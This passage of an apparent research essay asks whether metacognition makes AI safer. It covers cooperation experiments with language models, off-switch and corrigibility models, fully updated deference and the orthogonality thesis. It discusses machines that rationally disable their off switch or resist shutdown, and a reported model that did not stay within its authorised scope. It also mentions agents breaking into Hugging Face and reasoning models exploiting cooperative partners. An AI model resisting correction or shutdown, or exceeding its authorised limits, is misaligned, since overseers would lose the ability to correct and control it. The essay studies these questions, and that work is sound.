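| Model without reasoning → with reasoning | Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | Cooperation in the public goods game |
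|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 95% → 16% | 96% → 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 96% → 3% | 100% → 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 3% → 0% | 23% → 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → with extended thinking | 100% → 96% | 99% → 93% |

Cooperation fell in every pair, but by very different amounts. The Claude comparison is the most informative because the researchers used a single model and switched its extended thinking on or off. Its cooperation fell by only 4 and 6 percentage points in two games. In a third, where a player decides how many of 100 points to give to someone who has none, Claude's average gift fell from 41 to 32. Reasoning thus seems to have had some effect of its own, but differences in training may explain much of the larger gaps in other pairs.

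Li and Shirado also put GPT-4o and o1 into groups of four for ten rounds. All-GPT-4o groups earned 3,932 points on average, compared with 740 for all-o1 groups. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by benefiting from GPT-4o's contributions, but groups with more copies of o1 earned less overall. GPT-4o also gave less over time when grouped with o1. The researchers had told the models only that future interactions were uncertain, so the models could not easily calculate the future value of cooperating, but o1's approach still evidently worked badly when every member of the group was o1.

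In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of one model play a longer game of 15 rounds. As in the example above, each player had 20 tokens and the researchers multiplied contributions by 1.6. In each round, the players chose between a group that allowed rewards and punishments and one that did not. The four models without built-in reasoning gave between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average, and people in a similar earlier experiment had given 18.3. The reasoning models gave less, from 5.4 tokens for o1-mini to 12.6 for o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting.

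The comparison within o3-mini complicates this result. Its average contribution rose from 9.3 tokens with low reasoning effort to 11.1 with medium and 12.6 with high, although the researchers could afford only one run at the high setting, and free-riding was also common in that run. Earnings fell from 43.7 to 37.0 tokens per round, probably in part because the copies used more punishment relative to rewards, and each punishment token took three tokens from its target.

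Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also examined the models' stated reasons. Appeals to game theory were more common in groups whose cooperation collapsed, while mentions of collective welfare were more common in successful groups. These reasons are only suggestive evidence of why the groups differed, since models' explanations often don't reflect what produced their choices.

### Newer models

Experimental results from 2026 are less consistent. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared three older models without built-in reasoning (Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o) with three newer reasoning models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2) in a 20-round prisoner's dilemma. The older models cooperated between 43% and 57% of the time and the newer ones between 52% and 57%, so the newer models showed no general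 decline in cooperation.

The newer models were selective, however, cooperating with generous partners 91% of the time and with extortionate ones 18%. These partners were computer programs with fixed strategies. A generous program always rewarded cooperation and was lenient towards defection, while an extortionate one cooperated just enough to keep its partner cooperating. All three newer models also cooperated every time in a "harmony game", where cooperating is best for each player whatever the other does. The older models did so only about 60% of the time. Some of their failures to cooperate were evidently mistakes, which better reasoning can correct.

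In the last round, when a partner could no longer retaliate, the newer models behaved very differently. With generous partners, Claude always cooperated and GPT-5.2 always defected. Gemini always cooperated if the partner had a good reputation, and otherwise gave more weight to the partner's facial expressions. All three models could probably recognise that defecting would go unpunished, but not all of them took advantage of it.

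Affonso (2026) made a much larger comparison, of 25 models on 38 games, in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, while the models were much more alike in games that tested coordination and strategic thinking. A model's developer explained more of the variation in cooperation than its size, generation or reasoning ability did. When the same model was tested in standard and thinking versions, the two cooperated at similar rates. The two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.3% and 39.8% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time in its standard version and 26.5% in its thinking version.

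Training thus seems to influence a system's cooperation more than reasoning before acting does. This conclusion is tentative, because the most advanced models in Affonso's study played each game against each opponent only once, and those opponents all followed fixed strategies. The models in the study by de Melo and colleagues also differed in much more than reasoning. With smaller thinking budgets, the newer models still outperformed the older ones in the harmony game, so part of their advantage probably came from training.

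Cooperation can also decline without any explicit reasoning. *The Memory Curse* (2026) reports tests of models that had reasoning turned off and saw varying amounts of history. In a public goods game, Llama 4 Scout's cooperation fell from 100% to about 70% as the history got longer, while Llama 3.3 70B kept cooperating almost every time.

### Whether step-by-step reasoning is the right kind of metacognition

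Advocates of wise AI can reply that these experiments tested object-level reasoning, such as working through a payoff table step by step, rather than metacognition. Perspectival metacognition would involve considering how the game looks to the other players and whether maximising one's own tokens in this round is a sensible strategy. In one trial, GPT-4o's five steps were to clarify the objective, analyse cooperation, analyse defection, compare the outcomes, and finally consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest". None of these steps involved questioning the objective or considering the other players' interests.

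Some evidence supports this reply. *SODE* (2026) reports that reasoning models often calculated the expected value of a single turn and defected when defecting was not the best choice. Adding a reminder to the prompt, without changing the payoffs or rules, made a reasoning model distinguish more sharply between generous and extortionate partners (its score rose from 0.53 to 0.80) and cooperate more stably with generous ones. The reminder had little effect on a model without built-in reasoning. These results are roughly what we would expect if the reasoning model could already work out the best choice but was solving the wrong problem.

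GovSim, an earlier simulation by Piatti and colleagues (2024), produced a similar result. AI agents shared a limited resource, such as a stock of fish, and preserved it better when a prompt made them consider what would happen if everyone took too much. But such a prompt also does some of the calculation for the agents, so the improvement may not have come from considering other people's positions. *CoopEval* (2026) argues that simply encouraging models to be prosocial may not withstand real-world incentives and increasing capabilities, so it tests changes to the rules of the game instead.

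The reply also creates a problem for the advocates, because Johnson and colleagues count chain-of-thought prompting as metacognitive and so cannot easily exclude it when it reduces cooperation. The condition in which GPT-4o reassessed its first answer and became less cooperative is even harder to exclude.

Advocates could narrow the claim to perspectival skills, but they would have to define these skills without referring to cooperation. If they call reflection wise only when it leads to cooperation, no experiment could show that wise reflection fails to produce it. Viewpoint balancing is especially hard to define separately from cooperation. A prompt to recognise other players' interests might improve a model's understanding of the game, but a prompt to give those interests equal weight changes its goal. In the public goods game, that change alone would make contributing the better choice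 in a single round.

### An experiment that would separate them

A fair test would hold the model fixed and vary only how it reflects, as de Melo and colleagues recommend for reasoning in general. The same model would play the public goods game under three kinds of instruction, with the same amount of reasoning in each:

1. Unguided reasoning: think about the decision before making it.
2. Accuracy check: recheck the calculation and the assumptions behind it, including whether the game will continue.
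3. Perspective-taking: describe the game from each player's position and predict what each will do.

None of the instructions would mention fairness or recommend cooperation. The researchers would separately tell the model to maximise either its own tokens or the group's total, to distinguish the effect of perspective-taking from that of a change of goal. They would also disguise the game, since models have probably read about the standard version.

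The most informative results would come from the model with the selfish goal. Giving is the better policy in a game with a 75% chance of another round, against partners who stop giving for good after one defection. If perspective-taking increased giving more than the accuracy check did, that would be evidence of a distinct benefit. If both increased giving equally, ordinary checking would be enough. In a single-round game, neither should increase giving. If perspective-taking did, the instruction probably changed the model's goal or made it guess what the researchers wanted.

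The researchers should also compare the model's predictions about the other players with what those players do. A model might give more only because it has become more optimistic about its partners, which would show in its predictions. The test should cover models from several developers, because these differ so much in how cooperative they are, and include partners that adapt to the model's behaviour.

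A further condition would test whether the same skill helps a model exploit its partners. The partners would give in every round regardless of what the model did, so a selfish player would earn 44 tokens per round by keeping and 32 by giving. A model that understood its partners better should discover this sooner and give less. If the same instruction increased giving to partners who retaliate and reduced giving to partners who don't, it would have improved the model's understanding of others without making it more concerned for them.

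## Whether a system that knows its limits would defer to people

Epistemic deference is one of the six perspectival skills, so a wise AI system that disagrees with people should let them decide when they know better. Safety researchers often want a system to meet a stricter standard and let people stop it even when it believes they are wrong.

### Deferring to knowledge and accepting correction

Epistemic deference lasts only as long as the other person seems to know better. Daphne defers to her junior colleague because he knows the patient's history. If she studied the history herself and still disagreed, she would no longer have that reason to defer.

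Accepting correction means letting authorised people stop, change or overrule the system, whether or not it agrees. Suppose the hospital's medical director orders Daphne to end a treatment she is sure is right. If she argues her case but ends the treatment, she accepts correction without changing her mind. Researchers call an AI system with this disposition corrigible. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) quotes a 2015 definition by Soares and colleagues, under which a corrigible system "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention" despite default incentives to resist. ARCHES compares an incorrigible system to an employee who uses legal technicalities or manipulation to avoid dismissal.

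A system can accept correction without epistemic deference, or defer on most questions and still resist correction. A lawnmower stops when its owner switches it off, and it needs no metacognition to do so. An AI system might follow expert advice on almost everything but disable its off switch once it was convinced that the experts had made a mistake. Metacognition plausibly supports epistemic deference, because a system has to know its limits to recognise that someone else knows better. It is less clear that metacognition gives a system any reason to accept correction.

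### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, examined this question with a simple model. A machine with a fixed goal usually has a reason to keep its off switch out of reach, since it cannot achieve the goal once it is off. They asked whether a machine would behave differently if its goal was to serve a person and it was unsure what she wanted. The machine has an action in mind and three options:

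- Act at once, bypassing the person, for instance by disabling the off switch.
- Switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- Defer by proposing the action and waiting. The person then allows it or switches the machine off.

Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person if it is good and −20 if it is bad, and the machine is 90% confident that it is good. Acting is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7 on average. A person who always judged correctly would allow the good action and stop the bad one, so deferring to her would be worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 on average.

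Real people make mistakes. If the person errs at rate e, whether the action is good or bad, deferring is worth

0.9 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.1 × e × 20 = 9 − 11e

This is more than 7 if e is below 2/11, or about 18%. At 99% confidence, acting is worth 9.7 and deferring is worth 9.9 − 10.1e, so deferring is better only if the person errs less than about 2% of the time. In general, if the machine's confidence p is at least two thirds, deferring is best when e is below 2(1 − p) / (2 − p).

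| Confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | Error rate below which deferring is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | 0 | 6.7 | 50% |
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 99.9% | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% |

A machine that is aware of its uncertainty can therefore have a reason to defer to people, even if no one programmed it to obey. This awareness also protects against overconfidence. Suppose a machine believes it is 90% likely to be right but is actually 60% likely, and the person errs 20% of the time. The machine will act without deferring, because the person's error rate is above the threshold at which it stops deferring, and on average it will lose 2. Had it known its true accuracy, it would have deferred and gained 3.2 on average.

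But a machine loses this motive to defer when it correctly judges itself more reliable than the person. If the machine is right 99% of the time and the person 95%, acting is worth 9.7 and deferring about 9.4. The machine bypasses the person because it has judged both error rates correctly. Better metacognition would make it defer more often when its judgment is worse than the person's and less often when it is better.

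### What the result depends on

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that deferring to a perfectly rational person is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the machine thinks the action could be either good or bad. The benefit depends on the person's choice carrying information about the action. If lightning hit the off switch half the time, waiting would be worth 3.5 in the example, half the value of acting. A machine that thought people's decisions were just as random would have no reason to leave the switch enabled.

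They modelled human error differently from the flat rate e. In their model, people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, and the chance that a person allows an action worth U is

1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

where a larger β means a more erratic person. With β = 5, she would stop the good action 12% of the time but allow the bad one only 2% of the time. Deferring to her is worth about 7.9 at 90% confidence, which beats acting. At 99% confidence it is worth 8.7, which doesn't. When the machine is nearly certain, the person's rare failures to stop a bad action hardly matter to it, and her mistaken vetoes matter a great deal.

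If the machine's beliefs about the action's value follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the incentive to defer is

σ² × (how strongly the person's choice responds to the value) − |μ| × (chance that she overrules the machine's best guess)

Uncertainty and good human judgement raise the first term, and a strong expectation about the action raises the second. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the model to any pattern of belief and human error. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) found that when people are imperfectly rational, a machine will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain.

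In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the machine was most useful when it was perfectly calibrated, meaning that its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty gave it a stronger incentive to defer to people and leave its off switch alone, but also made it less useful, and the loss was steeper when it had more actions to choose from.

Refusing to defer is also sometimes reasonable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not offer her an off switch. The danger is that a very capable machine could apply the same reasoning to adults.

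### The price of obedience

In the basic game, the person makes one decision. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that receives an order at every step and gradually learns what the person wants with a robot that always obeys. Whenever the learning robot follows an order, it does as well as the obedient one, so it can do better only by sometimes disobeying. The best possible robot obeys every order only if the person never gives a bad one.

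The simulations involved choices among ten actions, with ten features that the person might care about. The robot became less obedient as it learned, until it followed only orders that were right. More erratic people were harder to learn from, but the robot eventually gained more by overruling them.

These results assume that the robot's model of the person is correct. Suppose a delivery robot considers speed and cost but not noise. If its owner orders it to take a slow, quiet route at night, the order will look like a mistake to the robot. In the simulations, robots whose models left out relevant features disobeyed too much and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots whose models included irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary but still learned what the person wanted.

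Milli and colleagues proposed a check that amounts to simple metacognition. The robot obeys its first ten orders and records how often it would have chosen the same action using its own model, with only that order as evidence. If the match is poor, the model probably lacks something, and the robot keeps obeying. This improved results when the model was missing features and did no harm otherwise. They conclude that robots should eventually decide when to obey, but that designers should err on the side of obedience in the meantime.

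### When each side knows something different

A machine may also be able to observe things that the person cannot. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) showed that this can be a reason for the machine not to defer, even if the person is perfectly rational and both have the same goals.

In their example, an assistant has code for deleting some files. The user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code is of the legacy or the modern type. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0. Running it has these payoffs:

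| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

The user doesn't know whether the code is legacy or modern, so if the assistant always asks, her best policy is to allow it only on version 2.0. The average payoff is then (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. Both do better if the assistant asks only about modern code, which is half of the cases, and runs legacy code without asking. This raises the average payoff to (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75.

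Garber and colleagues proved that an assistant can always defer to a person who knows everything it knows, and never needs to defer if it knows everything the person knows. When each knows something the other doesn't, giving the person more information, or the assistant less, sometimes makes the assistant defer less. Letting them communicate through a limited channel can also have this effect, even though communication never lowers the best achievable payoff. An assistant that accurately knows what it and the person can each see will therefore not necessarily leave more decisions to people.

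### Whether self-doubt favours deference

The off-switch argument treats the person's answer as useful information, which a machine would presumably seek if doing so had no drawbacks. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) points out that the mathematical result behind this argument depends on strong assumptions. The machine must maximise expected utility and be certain that it will update its beliefs correctly on new evidence.

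A machine that gives special weight to the worst case may avoid evidence because the evidence could mislead it. The requirement that the machine be certain it will update correctly is a bigger problem for advocates of metacognition. Perfect updating is computationally intractable, and any physical system can malfunction, so a machine with a realistic view of itself should admit some chance of mishandling what it learns. Neth shows that such a machine can sometimes rationally refuse free information, so knowing its limits can be a reason not to ask. However, the result only shows that such situations exist, and a small chance of mishandling an answer will often matter less than the answer's value.

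The machine may also misunderstand the answer. Neth adapts an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which an assistant named Rob considers booking a hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking could be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average. If Alice answers perfectly and Rob understands her perfectly, asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. But if Rob has more than about a 1.2% chance of confusing "yes" with "no", asking is worth less than booking without asking.

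### Uncertainty about the wrong thing

A machine can be uncertain about what people want and still be certain of something false. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) illustrates this with a programming error. A risky plan is worth 2 if a person has one set of preferences and −50 if she has another, and a safe alternative is worth 1. The machine doesn't know which preferences she has. In 10% of cases, a programmer has put a plus where there should be a minus, so the faulty machine calculates that the plan is worth either 2 or 54, both more than the safe alternative.

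The faulty machine is still uncertain about her preferences, but it would choose the risky plan under either possibility it considers. It therefore ignores a command to shut down, because learning about her preferences from the command would not change its decision. In 5% of cases, the machine is faulty and the plan is really worth −50. These cases lower her average outcome by 2.5, which is more than the other cases could add to it.

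Milli and colleagues' check would not necessarily help. Carey imagines a machine that treats two actions as the same. The person repeatedly chooses the better one, and the machine records a perfect prediction every time. When it starts to act for itself, it always performs the worse action. If the better action was shutting down, it would never shut down. This is another case of shared blind spots, because the monitor relies on the same faulty categories as the system it checks.

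Carey therefore wants shutdown to depend on a small module whose code engineers can verify, even if they have made mistakes elsewhere. In the example, a machine that always obeys the shutdown command restores an average gain of 0.9. But if the faulty machine can find a way to avoid the button, the loss returns. Rewarding the machine for shutting down doesn't solve this reliably, because too large a reward makes it shut down even when it is working well. Carey thinks a solution is feasible but does not provide one.

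### Fully updated deference

A machine that starts out with the right kind of uncertainty may still lose it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that in their game, the machine can learn what the person wants only from her decision. If it could learn in other ways, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed and then decide for itself.

In the example with 90% confidence, suppose the person errs 5% of the time. Deferring is then worth 9 − 0.55 = 8.45. The machine could reduce its own error rate to 1% if it first studied her past choices, and that would be worth 9 − 0.11 = 8.89. It would therefore do better to stay switched on and study her than to let her decide now.

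Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* develops this into a general objection. In its example, a machine thinks that one of three goals is right and that its programmers know which. It starts pursuing the first goal, sees them approach the off switch, and infers that this goal is wrong. If it had to act immediately, it could only compromise between the other two goals, which might satisfy neither. Shutting down would be better, because the programmers would then pursue the right goal themselves. But it could also avoid shutdown, gather evidence until it knew the right goal, and pursue that goal more effectively than they could. A machine that foresees this has a reason to resist shutdown even while it is uncertain which goal is right.

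Making the goal impossible to learn doesn't keep the machine deferring to people. It defers only because it believes that their behaviour reflects the right goal, and if their behaviour does reflect that goal, the machine can learn it by watching them.

Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes the argument as a response from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, to Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. The post gives the example of a machine that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour, and is uncertain only about the colour. The machine could learn the colour by asking people, but it would not learn that they don't want the paperclips.

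Defenders of the uncertainty approach reply that if the machine's range of possible goals includes the right one and it learns well, it will stop deferring only when it knows what people want. Shutting it down would then be a loss by those people's own standards. On this view, the real problem is the one Carey identified, a range that leaves out the right goal. This seems correct, but it means that uncertainty is no safeguard when the right goal is missing, which is when people would most need an off switch.

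Another reply is that full updating may be a long way off. Human preferences are complicated and keep changing, so a machine could have good reason to defer for years, giving researchers time to improve its model of people. People may also value being in control, in which case disabling the switch would itself be a loss to them. In the example, a loss above 0.44 would make deferring better than studying the person first. But a fixed loss would not deter a machine that expected to gain much more. A machine can also often study people with the switch intact, so the conflict arises only if it expects them to press the switch too soon.

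Arbital suggests that getting a machine to accept correction might require it to believe that its reasoning about goals is flawed in a way that further reasoning will not repair. With ordinary metacognition, however, a well-calibrated system that discovers a bias corrects for it, then trusts the corrected answer. To accept correction from people, it needs a reason to defer that still applies after it has corrected itself, such as a separate commitment to let authorised people decide.

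### A bias toward inaction

Such a commitment might come partly from the bias toward inaction that Johnson and colleagues propose, which rules out actions that risk harm under any of several conflicting norms. Suppose a hospital asks an AI agent to send a patient's genetic test results to her brother, who may have inherited the same condition. Some people would think it wrong to withhold the warning, and others would think it wrong to reveal her results without her consent. An agent with this bias would not send the results, because doing so risks harm under the privacy norm.

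The rule works only if the agent monitors accurately. If the agent is overconfident that nobody would object, it will never apply the rule. If it is too quick to see a risk, it will hardly ever act. With 20 norms and an independent 5% chance of a false alarm on each, it would block 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, of harmless actions.

The agent also needs metacognitive control to decide what to do after it stops. Inaction is most useful as a pause before asking someone. Doing nothing may harm the brother, whereas asking the patient could settle the matter quickly. Similarly, in the off-switch example, doing nothing at 90% confidence is worth 0, while asking a person who errs 5% of the time is worth 8.45.

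The bias toward inaction could also support accepting correction. Many people would regard disabling an off switch as harmful, so the rule would forbid it even when the system believed it knew better. Epistemic deference would end at that point. But on Johnson and colleagues' account, metacognition also chooses between strategies when they conflict, so the system could decide that the inaction rule doesn't apply to its own shutdown. To prevent this, designers would have to put the rule beyond the system's metacognitive control, much as Carey wants to separate the shutdown module.

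### What current models do

Recent experiments provide more evidence about models' confidence than about their willingness to hand over decisions. Overconfidence as large as Kaddour and colleagues found would remove most of the motive to defer. Before its programming tasks, Gemini 3 Pro was on average 99% confident that it would succeed. With the payoffs in the off-switch example, a machine that confident would defer only to someone who erred less than 2% of the time. If it succeeded only 22% of the time, as Gemini did, acting alone would lose more than 13 points per task.

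Models can turn down work that they expect to get wrong, as some did in the contract experiment by Barkan and colleagues. But no better-informed person was available to take over in that experiment, so it did not show whether the models would ask for help. The overall scores in *AbstentionBench* do not show how often models ask, because they combine requests for clarification with other ways of not answering. Developers can also arrange a handover themselves, as in the word-problem system that Shakarian describes, but the usefulness of that system is little evidence of whether a model would hand over a decision on its own initiative.

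Staying within authorised scope is closer to accepting correction. For example, if a user permits an agent to test one server and no others, the agent should respect that limit even if it believes that testing a second server would help. In September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

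The result is evidence that a very capable model can fail to stay within limits, and that OpenAI considered the failure serious enough to withhold a product. It doesn't show that poor metacognition was the cause. The model might have failed to detect that it was crossing a limit, and better monitoring could help with that. It might have been uncertain and continued anyway, as reasoning models often do with unsolvable problems, which would be a failure of control. Or it might have identified the limit and crossed it because doing so helped with the task. Better metacognition might not change that decision, and could help the model carry it out more effectively.

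Researchers could separate these explanations by asking a model to state its limits before it starts, then checking whether it recognises when it is about to cross one. They could also vary how clearly the instructions rank the limits against the task. In Ozer and Nti's experiment, adding one sentence about priorities was enough to prevent cheating, with no improvement in self-monitoring, which suggests that the clarity of the ranking matters.

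OpenAI also did not need GPT-6.1 Astra's agreement to cancel its release. Whether a model accepts correction becomes important once it is running and can act on outside systems, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.

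## The objection that metacognition serves any goal

A model that recognises a limit and crosses it anyway does not lack self-knowledge. The trouble is what it is trying to achieve. Sceptics of wise AI generalise from such cases. They accept that metacognition would make a system better at pursuing its goals, but deny that this would make it safe. Their objection has three premises:

1. Metacognition improves a system's choice of means, such as which strategy to use, when to check and whom to ask.
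2. Choosing better means to a goal leaves the goal unchanged.
3. A system with harmful goals is no safer for being better at achieving them.

It follows that metacognition alone does not make a system safe.

The objection concerns misaligned systems, so it doesn't undermine the case for metacognition in systems with good goals. A surgical robot, for example, is safer if it notices a fault in its own camera and stops. Whether metacognition is worth having overall therefore depends partly on how likely a system is to be misaligned. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system with good goals does 20 units of harm through accidents and a misaligned one does 100. Better metacognition halves the harm from accidents to 10 units, but makes the misaligned system more effective, raising its harm to 190. If the chance of misalignment is 20%, the expected harm rises from 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 100 = 36 units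 to 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 190 = 46. If the chance is 5%, the expected harm falls from 24 units to 19, and if it is 10%, the expected harm stays the same.

Advocates could therefore answer that misalignment is unlikely, but they mostly make the more ambitious argument that metacognition itself makes harmful goals or conduct less likely.

### The orthogonality thesis

The second premise applies the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom stated in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The thesis is that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, whereas an instrumental goal is a step towards something else. For example, a machine could be brilliant at engineering and use all of that skill to make paperclips.

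Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. On this definition, the thesis that intelligence can serve almost any goal is hard to deny, because a good method of searching for plans works whatever the plans are for. Someone might object that a very intelligent agent would form beliefs about what is good, and that these beliefs would move it to act. David Hume thought that beliefs never motivate anyone without a desire, which would answer the objection, but Bostrom does not rely on Hume. He argues that even if some beliefs can motivate by themselves, an agent might have a stronger desire that overrides them, or might become extremely intelligent without acquiring them. He allows a few exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory for a complicated goal, and an agent that wants to be stupid and can modify itself may not stay intelligent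 for long.

Sceptics of wise AI extend Bostrom's orthogonality thesis from intelligence to wisdom. The extension looks reasonable for much of metacognition, since strategies like checking one's reasoning or asking someone who knows more do not depend on what the reasoning is for.

The 2020 paper *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* distinguishes two versions of the orthogonality thesis. In the strong version, almost any level of intelligence is compatible with almost any goal in every environment. In the weak version, each pair is compatible in at least some environment. The weak version is enough to rule out a guarantee that wise systems will be safe. But neither version shows that wise systems are as likely to be harmful as foolish ones, because both are about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not how often they will occur.

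### Challenges to the thesis

A system that monitors its own thinking might also examine its goals and decide they are not worth pursuing, which would count against the second premise. The philosophers Müller and Cannon distinguish instrumental intelligence, which takes goals as given, from a general intelligence that could question them. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) discusses their challenge and asks why a supremely intelligent paperclip maker could not work out that preserving ecosystems is a better goal.

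The usual answer is that the machine needs a standard for comparing the two goals. If its only standard is the number of paperclips, preserving ecosystems will score badly, and the machine will have a reason to protect its present goal from change. The paper also describes a position that superintelligent agents could, and sometimes would, reflect on their final goals, then act on whatever goals they had afterwards, old or revised. On this account, reflection could change a system's goals but would not necessarily improve them. Change seems most likely when a system has several values, because it can then use one to criticise another, which a system with a single goal cannot do.

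A different challenge holds that some things are objectively wrong and that anyone who fully understands this is moved to avoid them, so a system that understood enough would become good. Bostrom replies that an agent might be excellent at finding means to ends but lack the faculty needed to grasp moral facts. He borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future suffering except when it will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thinks this preference is irrational, but the man could still plan superbly. Bostrom's reply works well for intelligence but less well for wisdom, because many people would call a faculty for grasping what matters wisdom. Advocates could therefore argue that a truly wise system would be good, but they would have to add this faculty to the account of wisdom by Johnson and colleagues, whose six perspectival skills do not include it.

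The most recent challenge comes from biology, where *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that stories about paperclip machines are highly unrealistic because they assume that intelligence and values are completely separate. Perception, learning and reasoning evolved to meet an organism's needs. What the organism learns therefore depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, so intelligence that evolved in this way is full of values from the start.

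This is a fair warning against treating intelligence as a neutral tool that someone later gives a goal. But it gives little reason to expect AI to be safe. Foxes and hares both have value-laden intelligence, and a fox uses its intelligence for its own benefit. If an AI system acquired values in the same way, they might well include its own survival, which would make it harder to switch off. The paper's argument also applies most directly to evolved organisms, while language models learn largely from text that people wrote. They may pick up values from that text, which contains cruelty as well as kindness.

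### Cleverness and practical wisdom

The idea that one skill can serve good and bad ends is much older than AI. In book VI of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle describes cleverness as the ability to find and carry out whatever leads to the target a person has set. Cleverness deserves praise if the target is noble, but is "mere smartness" if the target is bad. Practical wisdom requires cleverness but is not the same thing. Virtue makes a person aim at the right target and practical wisdom makes her take the right means, so nobody can be practically wise without being good.

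Aristotle's reason is that practical reasoning starts from a view of what is best, and only a good person sees this correctly, because wickedness distorts that view. A clever but wicked person may deliberate correctly in the sense that he gets what he set out to get, but what he gets is a great evil.

He also gives a test that separates practical wisdom from ordinary skill. In an art, someone who makes a mistake on purpose is better than someone who makes it by accident. A pianist who plays a wrong note as a joke is no worse a pianist. But a person who knowingly does wrong is less wise than one who does so by mistake. Metacognition seems more like a skill by this test, because a system that confidently states an answer it knows is probably false, in order to mislead, has still monitored itself well.

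In Aristotle's terms, the sceptics are claiming that metacognition is part of cleverness. If they are right, advocates have described one ability that practical wisdom needs and called it practical wisdom.

### A humble swindler

The six perspectival skills provide a test of this claim. Suppose a swindler sells shares in a nonexistent fund. He is modest about his abilities and very good at imagining how things look to his victims. The table compares him with an honest financial adviser.

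| Skill | The honest adviser | The swindler |
|---|---|---|
| Intellectual humility | Admits that she does not understand a product and declines to sell it | Knows which questions he cannot answer convincingly and steers away from them |
| Scenario flexibility | Plans for a fall in the market | Plans for a police inquiry |
| Context adaptability | Sees that a young client can take more risk than a retired one | Sees that a pitch that fooled teachers will not fool accountants |
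| Epistemic deference | Takes a tax lawyer's advice | Takes a forger's advice |
| Perspective seeking | Asks a client's family about their worries, in order to address them | Asks the same question, in order to learn which lies will reassure them |
| Viewpoint balancing | Finds a plan that is fair to both husband and wife | Finds an offer that neither of them will veto |

The first five skills help the swindler. Without them, he would be caught sooner and do less damage. Viewpoint balancing, which means recognising and integrating conflicting interests, is harder to classify. The swindler recognises his victims' interests and plans around them as obstacles. If "integrating" an interest means giving it weight for the sake of the person who has it, he lacks the skill. But then the skill includes a value, and he lacks it because he does not care about his victims, however well he understands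 them.

Someone might reply that the swindler isn't really wise, because he could have had a better life as an honest man, with real friends and no fear of arrest. That may be true of most swindlers, but the reply depends on human needs such as friendship and a clear conscience, which an AI system might not have.

### A dilemma about the meaning of wisdom

Advocates can either deny that the swindler is wise, because wisdom includes concern for the common good, or accept that he is, because wisdom consists only of strategies and the metacognition that manages them.

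Psychologists have defined wisdom in both ways. Johnson and colleagues describe Balance Theory, in which wise people use their knowledge and skills for the common good by balancing their own interests with those of others and of society. They also describe the Berlin Wisdom Model, in which wisdom is expertise in important and difficult matters of life, combined with metacognitive strategies that take account of context, uncertainty and the variety of people's values. The swindler isn't wise according to Balance Theory, but he might do quite well by the standard of the Berlin model.

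If wisdom includes concern for others, a wise system would be safer. But developers would have to give it that concern, which is the alignment problem, and improving its metacognition would not solve that. If wisdom doesn't include concern for others, developers could build a wise system without solving the alignment problem, but it might behave like the swindler.

Metacognition is still useful under the first option, because good intentions can do harm without good judgement. Aristotle compares natural good qualities without reason to a strong body without sight, which may stumble badly. A medical system that cares about patients but can't tell when it is out of its depth will hurt some of them. On this view, concern and metacognition are both necessary, which is a problem for the suggestion by Johnson and colleagues that wise reasoning could perhaps replace alignment. The dilemma doesn't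 undermine their more cautious proposal to add wise reasoning to alignment.

The paper's list of outstanding questions includes whether someone could use wise AI for malicious ends, and whether greater wisdom would make this problem better or worse.

### Wise people are kinder

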